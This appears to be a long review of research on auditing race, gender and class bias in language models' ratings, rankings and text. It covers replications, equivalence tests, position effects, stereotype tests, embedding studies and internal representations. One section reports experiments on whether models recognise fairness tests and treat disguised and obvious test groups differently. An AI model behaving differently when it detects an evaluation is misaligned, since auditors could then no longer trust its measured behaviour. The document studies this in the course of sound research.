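Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each appeal appeared under names suggesting a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

| Compared with white claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
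|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | no clear effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the Hispanic ranking penalty just includes zero, so the evidence for a reversal comes mainly from Asian claimants. The effects are also small, as a loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in about one in 15 rankings.

When the appeals in a group differed only in the claimant's name, most models divided the money equally. Lukk calls these groups transparent because the comparison is obvious. In disguised groups, the claimants also described different situations, and the typical model split the money equally between races only 2 percent of the time. The average gap between white claimants and the others rose from $36 to $121, or about 5 percent of an equal $2,500 share. Some of this increase may be noise, because the measure ignores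 the direction of each model's gap and random differences can be larger when the splits are unequal.

The reason for needing help mattered much more than race or gender. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job.

### Disguising a ranking

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 résumés, 12 consumer credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, all without names, from *AgentFairBench*, a public benchmark by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026). They added the same 40 names that Lukk had used and tested two open models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three commercial ones (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model rated every profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups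 of four, with ties allowed. The models answered 40,726 requests, including those in side experiments.

If the four profiles in a ranking differ in quality, their order will mostly reflect quality. To separate this from the effect of race, the researchers rotated the names. Lukk's version of the rotation works like this, with the profiles numbered 1 to 4:

| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
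|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four prompts, each race appears once with every profile and once in every place on the list. Averaging each race's ranks therefore cancels out the effects of profile quality and list position, and no single prompt looks like a test of race.

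To check how small a bias their analysis could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The analysis could therefore detect a large bias reliably, but not one as small as those Lukk reported.

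The equivalence tests use the sizes of Lukk's effects as their margins, 0.090 rating points for the Black advantage and 0.067 positions for the Asian penalty. A result passes only if the data rule out an effect as large as the published one.

### No clear reversal in three domains

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

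In the main test, the gap between Black and white job applicants changed by only 0.01 standard deviations from ratings to rankings, but the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.15 to 0.17) is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk found. The equivalence tests provide stronger evidence. This table shows the Black-white gaps, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. Positive numbers favor Black applicants.

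| Domain | Rating gap (points) | Rules out 0.090 points? | Ranking gap (positions) | Rules out 0.067 positions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | Yes | +0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | Yes |
| Lending | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | Yes | no clear effect | No |
| Triage | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | Yes | no clear effect | No |

The hiring rating narrowly passes the test, whose 90 percent interval ends at 0.084 points. The study could reliably detect ranking gaps only down to 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could exist there.

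The first set of hiring rankings was also too small to rule out such a penalty. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran collected four times as many additional rankings. The combined data rule out a gap of more than 0.052 positions in either direction for Black applicants. The penalty in Lukk's study fell mainly on Asian applicants, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, even in hiring.

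Lukk's data cast doubt on Vohra and Ravikiran's suggestion that Lukk's ban on ties may have helped produce the reversal. Models tried to give tied ranks in only 0.06 percent of the disguised race groups, yet the Asian penalty was larger in disguised groups (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050).

When the five newer models judged Lukk's original appeals, they rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher than white claimants and ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower than white claimants. Both differences are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both confidence intervals include zero. The aid appeals may produce a reversal that job and loan applications don't, or Lukk's small effects may have been partly chance.

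The rankings also provide little evidence about close contests. The disguised groups mixed profiles from four levels of quality, so two applicants were seldom close enough for a name to decide their order. In the transparent groups the profiles were identical, and the models ranked them as tied. Castleman and colleagues found that race and gender worked partly as tie-breakers between résumés, and both tests could miss a bias of that kind.

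### Is the rating advantage real?

The 0.047-point advantage for Black job applicants equals one extra point on about 1 application in 21. It did not appear in shortlisting, where the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The narrow interval suggests that nearly every profile got the same decision under every name, which left little room for bias to appear.

The advantage could be noise. The lending result shows why correcting for multiple tests matters. If there were no real differences, a single comparison would produce a gap that far from zero about 3 times in 1,000, but a study making 36 independent comparisons would find at least one about 9 percent of the time. The hiring gap is weaker still, and only two of the five models individually showed a gap distinguishable from zero.

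The gap could also be a small, consistent effect. Four of the five models rated Black job applicants higher, and the lending gap is almost the same size as the hiring gap. The models Lukk tested, and most of those tested by Gaebler and colleagues, also rated Black applicants higher. The hiring and lending results aren't fully independent, because both use the same 40 names, but leaving out any one name made little difference.

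Morla and colleagues found some further support when they had four models score hiring profiles from 0 to 100 under names suggesting white, Black or Hispanic men and women. Four of the 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt showed significant differences between groups after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names received the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest-scoring group. However, in one combination that narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest by a wider margin, and the study used profiles from the same benchmark as Vohra and Ravikiran.

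Together, these results make a small real advantage in ratings somewhat more likely than pure noise. The advantage is in the same direction as the gaps in most newer résumé-screening models and opposite to the penalty GPT-4 Turbo gave Black mortgage applicants. It may depend on whether models reason before answering. Vohra and Ravikiran switched off reasoning where they could. When they switched it on for two models, the hiring advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but the second estimate is too imprecise to show that reasoning caused the drop.

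### Two false gaps

Both research groups found errors in their own work that would have looked like bias. An early draft by Morla and colleagues compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The first figure was about 2.4 times the second, which the draft treated as substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is usually wider than the gap between two. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the expected ratio is

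2.534σ ÷ 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

Almost all of the apparent bias therefore came from comparing six numbers with two. Any audit that reports the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring groups needs to allow for this.

Vohra and Ravikiran made an error in a side experiment on the wording of the rating instruction. Their schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker résumés, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, one rewording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants' ratings. When the researchers compared ratings of the same résumés, the apparent effect shrank to 0.01 points.

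### Ties and recognized tests

The models tied every group of identical profiles whose names suggested different races. They also tied every group whose names suggested the same race and gender and whose profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. They never tied the disguised groups. Equal ranks are correct for equal applicants, so the ties don't show that a model was hiding a preference or that it would treat people equally when their applications differ.

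Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the models recognized the tests by showing each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asking what the request was for. The table gives the share of answers that described the request as a test of fairness or bias.

| Group of profiles | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names of different races | 100% | 89% |
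| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised test of race | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised, with no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question listed a fairness test as a possible purpose, which seems to have led models to pick it. They chose it for about three-quarters of the disguised groups that contained no racial contrast. Answers to the open question are therefore a better guide, and they suggest that the disguise usually worked. Models were asked both questions after ranking, so their answers can't show what they had noticed while ranking.

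Lukk suspects that models split money equally in transparent groups because they recognize a test. The ties over hobbies fit a simpler explanation, that models treat identical applications alike. But these ties don't rule out Lukk's explanation, because the models identified the hobby groups as tests just as often.

An auditor who shows a model several identical files side by side will therefore learn almost nothing about its biases. Showing one file at a time, as the mortgage and résumé audits did, avoids the problem. When a request contained only one profile, the models' answers to the open question essentially never described the request as a fairness test.

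### The advantage of being listed first

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Listing order therefore appears to matter nearly twice as much as race or gender, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so the demographic effect could be larger.

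In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) found position and gender effects of similar size in the experiments published by the Manhattan Institute. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 situations. In half the situations, the person chosen received something desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in half something undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped, so a model that ignored gender would choose women exactly half the time.

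For desirable outcomes, the models chose women 56.4 percent of the time. The share of pairs in which a model chose the woman both times was therefore about 13 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the man both times. When the prompt omitted the gender field but kept the names, the models chose women 54.1 percent of the time. For undesirable outcomes, they chose men 51.3 percent of the time. White candidates were at a very small disadvantage for desirable outcomes, but it disappeared when names were the only sign of ethnicity.

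The models chose the first-listed person 57.2 percent of the time for desirable outcomes, but position had little or no effect on undesirable ones. Position was less well controlled than gender, because swapping the labels didn't change the order of the documents, so a model could have chosen the first document because it was better. Over hundreds of pairs, though, differences in quality should mostly cancel out.

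Some older models depended on position far more. *Fragile preferences* reports that when GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman in 54.8 percent of pairs, but picked the applicant in its favored position in 92.8 percent. Claude 3 Haiku picked the applicant in its own favored position in 84.3 percent of pairs, and Llama 3 8B did so in 72.3 percent.

A position effect can become a demographic one if the order of the list is related to group membership. A list sorted by surname, for example, would always put Chen ahead of Washington. Rozado recommends running each decision several times with the candidates in random order and averaging the results.

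Comparing candidates may also reveal a gender bias that doesn't appear in individual scores. In an earlier study by Rozado (2025), *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, models favored women when choosing between two résumés but treated men and women more equally when rating each résumé separately. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gender gap in either format. The difference may come from the newer models they tested or from their prompts, which signaled gender only through names and had the models rank four candidates of varying quality.

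### Multiple choice, rating scales and free text

The form of the answer can also change which model looks most biased. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 360 gender questions from the BBQ stereotype benchmark to three small models. The models answered by multiple choice, by rating their agreement with a statement, or in free text. For half of the questions, the text gave too little information to answer, and these are the bias scores for that half:

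| Model | Multiple choice | Rating scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

A score of 100 means that every answer followed the stereotype, and −100 that every answer went against it. Mistral 7B was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, while the reverse was true of Gemma 3 12B.

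The formula for the score helps explain Mistral's improvement:

bias score = share of questions answered with a person × tilt toward the stereotype × 100

The correct response to these questions is that the text doesn't give the answer. In multiple choice, Mistral named a person 36.5 percent of the time, so its score of 16.4 implies a tilt of about 0.45. In free text, it named a person only 2.5 percent of the time, and its score of 1.4 implies a tilt of about 0.56. Mistral therefore scored lower in free text because it named a person far less often, but when it did name one, it leaned toward the stereotype at least as strongly as in multiple choice.

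Gemma's score of almost zero on the rating scales is misleading for another reason. About 24 percent of its ratings strongly supported the stereotype, but equally strong ratings in the other direction canceled them out. Scores also depended on the order of the multiple-choice options. Mistral's ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 on questions that used labels such as "man" and "woman".

These three models are much smaller than the leading ones, and another model classified their free-text answers, sometimes incorrectly. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found related problems in ten larger models. When the models had to choose between equally qualified job candidates, they mostly favored women, but their free-text descriptions of people followed gender stereotypes. The model rankings from eight tests of gender bias agreed no more than would be expected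 by chance. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, a company that used one of these tests to choose the fairest model could easily pick a different model if it used another test.

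## Whether stereotype tests and written answers predict biased scores

Text audits are cheaper than audits of decisions because one set of questions works for any model and any use, but their results may not predict whether a model's scores will be biased. In the most direct test so far, published in August 2026, Abdullah X measured how strongly eight models associated certain Chilean surnames with high social status, then had the same models score applicants with those surnames. Most of the models made strong associations, but the surnames barely affected their scores. Other researchers have found the reverse, with almost no sign of bias on a test but biased salary advice afterward.

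### Guessing status from a surname

Surnames carry a lot of information about class in Chile. Abdullah X cites research on more than four million residents of Santiago, in which high-status surnames formed a distinct cluster concentrated in wealthy neighborhoods. The experiment used 10 elite surnames, 10 common ones and 10 rare ones with no particular status. Because elite surnames tend to be unusual, the rare names helped check whether a model was responding to status or only to unfamiliar names.

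In the association test, the model divided 100 probability points among ranked outcomes for a person with a given surname. One version asked about the prestige of the person's university and another about the type of secondary school. If the model put 70 points on the high-status outcomes for an elite surname and 30 for a common one, the association would be 40 points. The model had to give an answer in these versions, but a separate version allowed it to reply that a surname wasn't enough information.

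To test the models' decisions, Abdullah X created 192 fictional applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's file contained four kinds of relevant evidence and stated how much weight each kind should carry. The models scored every file three times, once with an elite surname, once with a common surname and once with no name.

This table compares elite surnames with common ones. The last column shows how often the model inferred status from an elite surname when it could decline.

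| Model | Association (points) | Effect on score (standard deviations) | Inferred status when free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.031 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 | 5% |
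| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | 0% |

Every association except GPT-5.4 Nano's was statistically significant. All eight models also gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than rare ones, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

Five models, including the three with the strongest associations, passed the equivalence test, with effects on scores reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The two GPT models failed because their scores were too erratic for a precise estimate. The width of GPT-5.4 Nano's confidence interval implies that its scores for the same applicant under two surnames often differed by tens of points, in both directions.

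Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a detectable preference for elite surnames, and it had one of the weakest associations. If no model had a real preference, at least one of the eight would still produce a result this strong about 28 percent of the time. Abdullah X had planned repeat runs that could have helped settle the question, but canceled them because spending was 35 cents over a preset limit of $6.75.

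The two versions of the association test also gave different results. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max always declined to infer status in the version that let them decline, so an auditor who used only that version would have missed associations of about 40 points. Gemini and Claude inferred status from every elite surname but didn't score elite applicants higher.

Qwen did score files with a surname lower than the same files without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames and 3.3 points for common ones. A test of what the surnames suggest about status would not reveal this effect.

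The design of the files probably limited the effect of surnames on the scores. Each file listed the factors to consider and their weights, and Gemini's scores were on average only 1.4 points from the exact weighted result, which left almost no room for a surname to matter. When Abdullah X removed the weights, the differences between elite and common surnames were still not significant after correction for multiple tests. But real files are often less complete, and Salinas and colleagues found that names affected GPT-4's opening offers for a bicycle most when the prompt gave no other details. Even complete files don't always prevent bias, since GPT-4 Turbo charged Black mortgage applicants more despite having their full financial details.

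### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.20 across the eight models between the strength of a model's associations and the bias in its scores. A correlation close to 1 would mean that models with stronger associations consistently had more biased scores. With only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. That range includes strong relationships in either direction, so the result doesn't show that the relationship is weak.

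Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units. The correlation of 0.20 was calculated in raw score points, but the models didn't all use the same scale. Llama 4 Maverick's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with about 28 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Measuring every effect in standard deviations, as in the table, changes the correlation to −0.19.

A more detailed comparison used ten pairs of surnames in each model, for 80 data points in total, and found a correlation of 0.07. If the points were independent, the interval would be about −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong relationship. They aren't fully independent, because ten come from each model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

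The decision effects also varied too little for any test to predict them well. The difference in size between the associations and the effects is better evidence. Gemini scored the two groups of surnames alike, despite a 62-point association that would alarm most auditors. An earlier exploratory phase found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 Mini. The model associated elite surnames with attending a prestigious institution 17 points more strongly than common surnames, but its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.002 points across 2,000 academic selection prompts.

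### Knowledge tests and salary advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* describes a mismatch in the other direction. The researchers first assigned identities to four models with sentences such as "You are a female", and gave them 1,800 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test. They compared accuracy between pairs of identities in each of 18 subjects. Of the 720 comparisons, 5 showed a significant difference, and 2 remained significant after correction. Chance alone could have produced up to about 36 significant differences.

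The researchers then gave the identity to the user instead and asked what salary to request for a specialist job in Denver. The prompts covered five fields at junior and senior level, and each ran 30 times. This time 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often suggested lower salaries for women than for men, and lower ones for refugees than for expatriates. In the most extreme comparison, suggested salaries were significantly higher for a "Male Asian expatriate" than for a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

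These counts measure how often the suggestions differed, not by how much. The extreme comparison combined the identities with the highest and lowest average suggestions, so it represents the worst case. Being a refugee may also indicate something about a person's recent work history, so that difference is harder to call bias than a difference between men and women.

The knowledge test was also unlikely to predict salary advice. It measured whether a model got worse at physics when answering as a woman, which has little to do with the salary it would recommend for a woman. An auditor would do better to ask the model about women and pay.

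In a third experiment, the user stated an identity, answered a knowledge question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. In every comparison with a significant gender difference, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. The same study found an advantage for women when models graded answers and a disadvantage when they advised on salaries, which makes it harder to generalize from one test. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the particular biases may have changed.

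Attitude questions have a similar weakness. *BiasLab* (2026), a text audit of workplace topics, states that its results describe how models respond to statements, not how they behave in a hiring process. It argues that the results still matter because, in a separate experiment, people followed a racially biased AI's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. But that experiment started with biased recommendations, so it doesn't show that a model's views on a statement lead to them. GPT-4 Turbo's assurance that it was impartial did not predict its mortgage decisions.

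A text audit can also miss a bias because nobody thought to test for it. Arcuschin and colleagues used an automated search to find details that changed hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Besides gender and race, they found effects from Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of an applicant's writing, which earlier manual audits of these tasks hadn't covered.

### Word associations and choices between two people

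The best-known evidence that associations predict decisions comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted a psychological test that measures people's associations indirectly, because people may deny a prejudice that still affects how quickly they link certain words.

An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), describes the tests in detail. GPT-4 did very well on existing tests. When BBQ questions didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98 percent of the time. It also showed minimal differences between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

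In the new association test, the model received a list of words and wrote one of two names or groups next to each. For gender and school subjects, the score is

bias = share of girls' subjects that fit the stereotype + share of boys' subjects that fit it − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In a typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. This answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In a test of race, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

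Models then wrote short profiles of two people and assigned them to two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. It also tended to assign Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings.

The study tested eight models on 21 stereotypes. On average, the models showed significant associations for 19 and significant bias in decisions for 19, but not the same 19. They didn't significantly associate Asian and Hispanic names with negative words, yet their decisions about those names were biased. For Buddhism and body weight, they showed significant associations but no significant bias in decisions. Larger models also tended to have stronger associations without making more biased decisions.

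Bai and colleagues tested the connection more directly by having GPT-4 take an association test and make a decision in the same prompt. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be about 73 percent at a score of 1.

This is evidence of a connection, but the method may have strengthened it. GPT-4's answers to the association test were still in the prompt when it made the decision, so if it had just written "wedding" next to "Julia", it might simply have continued the pattern. The decisions also used material very similar to the test's. In one that nearly repeated the word test, GPT-4 chose which of two children should draw something "painful" and which should draw something "joyful".

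The format also matters, since GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it saw only one person and answered yes or no. For example, it agreed 91 percent of the time that female students should study science, and 100 percent of the time that they should study the humanities. Abdullah X's applicants also appeared one at a time, with far more relevant evidence, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An association seems most likely to affect a decision when the model must choose between two people and has little other information.

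Later studies also found that models can pass direct questions and still make stereotyped associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported this for race. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used Bai and colleagues' method in several languages and found that models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". The size of such effects is harder to interpret. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on the original study, points out that the measured size depends on which prompts researchers sample, and that there is no agreed standard for choosing them.

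### Text tests that disagree

Text tests can disagree even when they cover the same groups. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven kinds of task about groups defined by caste, race, religion and other traits. It measured the share of answers, excluding refusals, that followed a stereotype, with 50 percent meaning no preference.

GPT-5.4 Mini refused 23 percent of the questions that asked it to choose which group should receive authority or resources. When it did answer, it followed the stereotype essentially every time, compared with 57 percent of the time when it completed sentences about the same groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the stereotype in 16 percent of its answers about which of two scenarios was more plausible.

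Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI vendor Enkrypt AI, conclude that safety training teaches models to resist stereotypes in obvious tests but not in subtle ones. Their averages don't fit this conclusion well. Models gave stereotyped answers 98 percent of the time on the most obvious test, a direct choice between groups, compared with 82 percent on sentence completion.

A question about who should get a job doesn't test hiring decisions if it includes no information about the candidates. GPT-5.4 Mini was also in Abdullah X's experiment, where it scored complete files and showed no detectable preference for elite surnames. The two experiments used different groups, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but they show that a model's answers to questions without evidence may be a poor guide to how it decides when it has evidence.

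### Earlier evidence from word embeddings

Researchers ran into this problem before chatbots, when many language systems relied on *word embeddings*. These represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. A popular test called WEAT measured bias in embeddings by checking, for example, whether male words were closer than female words to career words. Researchers often assumed that reducing this bias would also make systems built on the embeddings fairer.

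In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in the systems built with them, using hundreds of trained models. They deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, built systems with them, and measured the bias of both. Some systems worked out whom English pronouns referred to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

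No correlation between bias on the WEAT test and bias in the system held across tasks and languages. One type of embedding showed a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task, where the test and the system both involved common career words. Most other combinations showed no correlation, and a few showed a negative one, meaning that reducing the measured bias went along with a less fair system.

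Two later papers help explain the inconsistency. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words to measure both kinds of bias. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the embeddings had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system had a gap of about 0.1 in F1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset. With a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5 percent of the variation.

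An association test therefore predicts bias best when it closely resembles the application, in which case an auditor may as well test the application itself. Bai and colleagues' two tasks shared a prompt and much of their content, which is also a reason for caution about the link they found. However, the old systems were much simpler than current models, so their exact correlations are weak evidence about current ones.

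### Unlearning stereotypes before a decision

A model's associations could contribute to its decisions even if they can't predict which of several models is fairest. Researchers can test this by changing the associations in one model and checking whether its decisions change. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, which provides the best evidence that stereotypes matter for tabular decisions.

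The training material consisted of questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The measure was the gap between the two answers' probabilities, after scaling them to add up to 100 percent. Before the training, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 78 percent to the stereotyped answer and 22 percent to the other, a gap of 56 percentage points.

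The training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the alternative and penalized any remaining difference between the two. It also kept the model's responses to neutral prompts close to its original ones. The penalty was essential, because an ordinary unlearning method without it changed Gemma 2 2B from strongly favoring the stereotyped answers to always choosing the opposite ones.

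The researchers then fine-tuned the original and altered models to predict employment, income and credit risk from rows of data. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, between men and women before and after the stereotype training. The last three rows are demographic parity gaps.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype questions | 56.0 → 5.9 | 61.4 → 9.2 | 41.8 → 2.9 |
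| Employment | 5.1 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Income (Adult) | 30.8 → 30.3 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| German credit | 5.0 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 7.8 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The gap in decisions shrank in eight of nine cases. Across the study's three fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved, with no significant change in accuracy. If the training had no effect, at least eight of nine cases would improve about 2 percent of the time. That calculation treats the nine cases as independent, although they come from the same three models and three datasets.

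The training removed 85 to 93 percent of the gap on stereotype questions but only 2 to 3 percent of the gap in income predictions. An ordinary logistic regression, which has no prior information about stereotypes, had an income gap of 32.6 points, so most of the language models' income gap probably comes from the data. The changes on German credit were larger but inconsistent, and Llama's gap more than doubled.

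Stereotype training worked much better when combined with added copies of the training rows in which the gender was switched. The researchers used each language model only to turn rows into numbers for a logistic regression. With the combination, the employment gap fell from between 7 and 8 points to about 1.5. Stereotype training alone left it between 5 and 7 points, and the added copies alone left it between 6 and 8.

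The researchers measured these gaps between different groups of people, not within matched pairs. They also didn't test whether training on as much unrelated text would have changed the decisions to the same extent. Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish a direct relationship between the two kinds of bias. Still, the results suggest that stereotypes contribute to some gaps in tabular decisions, but that nearly eliminating stereotypes on a text test can leave most of a gap.

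### When average scores don't show who gets chosen

An audit of a model's scores measures something much closer to its decisions than an audit of its text does. But groups with the same average score can still be selected at different rates when an employer has a limited number of places, and which group does better can depend on how many places there are.

Suppose a model scores eight applicants on a 5-point scale. Those from group A score 5, 3, 3 and 3, and those from group B all score 3.5. Both groups average 3.5, so the score gap is zero. If the employer takes the applicants with the highest scores, the result depends on the number of places:

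| Places | Chosen from group A | Chosen from group B | Demographic parity gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +25 points |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −50 points |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −75 points |

Cyberey and colleagues recommend a different measure, the *rank-biserial correlation*. It compares every applicant in group A with every applicant in group B:

rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A scores higher − share in which B scores higher

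This example has 16 pairs. The group A applicant with a 5 beats all four from group B, which gives group A 4 wins. The other three from group A lose to all four, which gives it 12 losses. The result is 4/16 − 12/16, or −0.5. This correctly indicates that group B will do better when there are four places, but it is wrong when there is only one, because that place goes to group A.

To see which measure works better, the researchers tested ten open models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. The models judged whether generated résumés fitted one of four jobs, and the probability of "Yes" was the score. Each pool contained eight candidates, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. The researchers simulated 1,800 rounds of selection and compared each group with white men. They also had the models grade essays on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared the grades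 of native English speakers with those of students from ten Asian countries and territories.

These are the correlations between each measure and the demographic parity gap among the people chosen:

| Measure | Résumé screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For résumés, the rank-biserial correlation accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in who was chosen. The score gap accounted for less than 2 percent when there was a single place to fill, and its correlation never rose above 0.19 with up to five places.

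The distribution of scores probably explains why the score gap worked for essays but not for résumés. Essay scores were spread fairly evenly around the average, while most résumé scores were bunched together, with a few far lower. A very low score can reduce a group's average considerably, even though that candidate had little chance of being chosen. Small differences among the top candidates decide who gets the place but hardly affect the average.

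A company that chose a model by its score gap could therefore choose a less fair one. When Cyberey and colleagues used the score gap to rank the ten models by fairness in résumé screening, models with larger selection gaps often ranked above those with smaller ones. The score gap also underestimated the disadvantage to white women and overestimated the disadvantage to Hispanic men.

The rank-biserial correlation is better than an average for this comparison because it summarizes the ordering of candidates, which determines who gets chosen. But it can't replace a test of the actual decision. An employer that knows how many people it will interview can simulate choosing that many and measure the gap directly.

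## Equal outputs with unequal internal representations

Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026) that even testing a model's decisions can miss a hidden bias. They gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage files that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved both groups at nearly the same rate, but its internal activity differed between them. When the researchers exaggerated that difference, almost all of the approvals they tested became denials. This shows that exaggerating the difference enough can change the model's decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that the difference affects applicants in ordinary use.

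The finding of equal treatment is well supported. Each file gave the applicant's name, credit-score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and the model answered A to approve or B to deny. The answers differed in only 22 pairs. Only the white-named applicant was approved in 12 of them, and only the Black-named applicant in the other 10. The resulting gap of 0.13 percentage points would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point. The model's confidence in its decisions, based on the probabilities behind the one-letter answers, was also nearly the same for both groups.

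### Measuring the hidden difference

A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which the next layer processes further. To isolate the effect of the names at one layer, the researchers compared the numbers for the two files in each pair and averaged the results:

difference vector = average of (activity for the Black-named file − activity for the white-named file)

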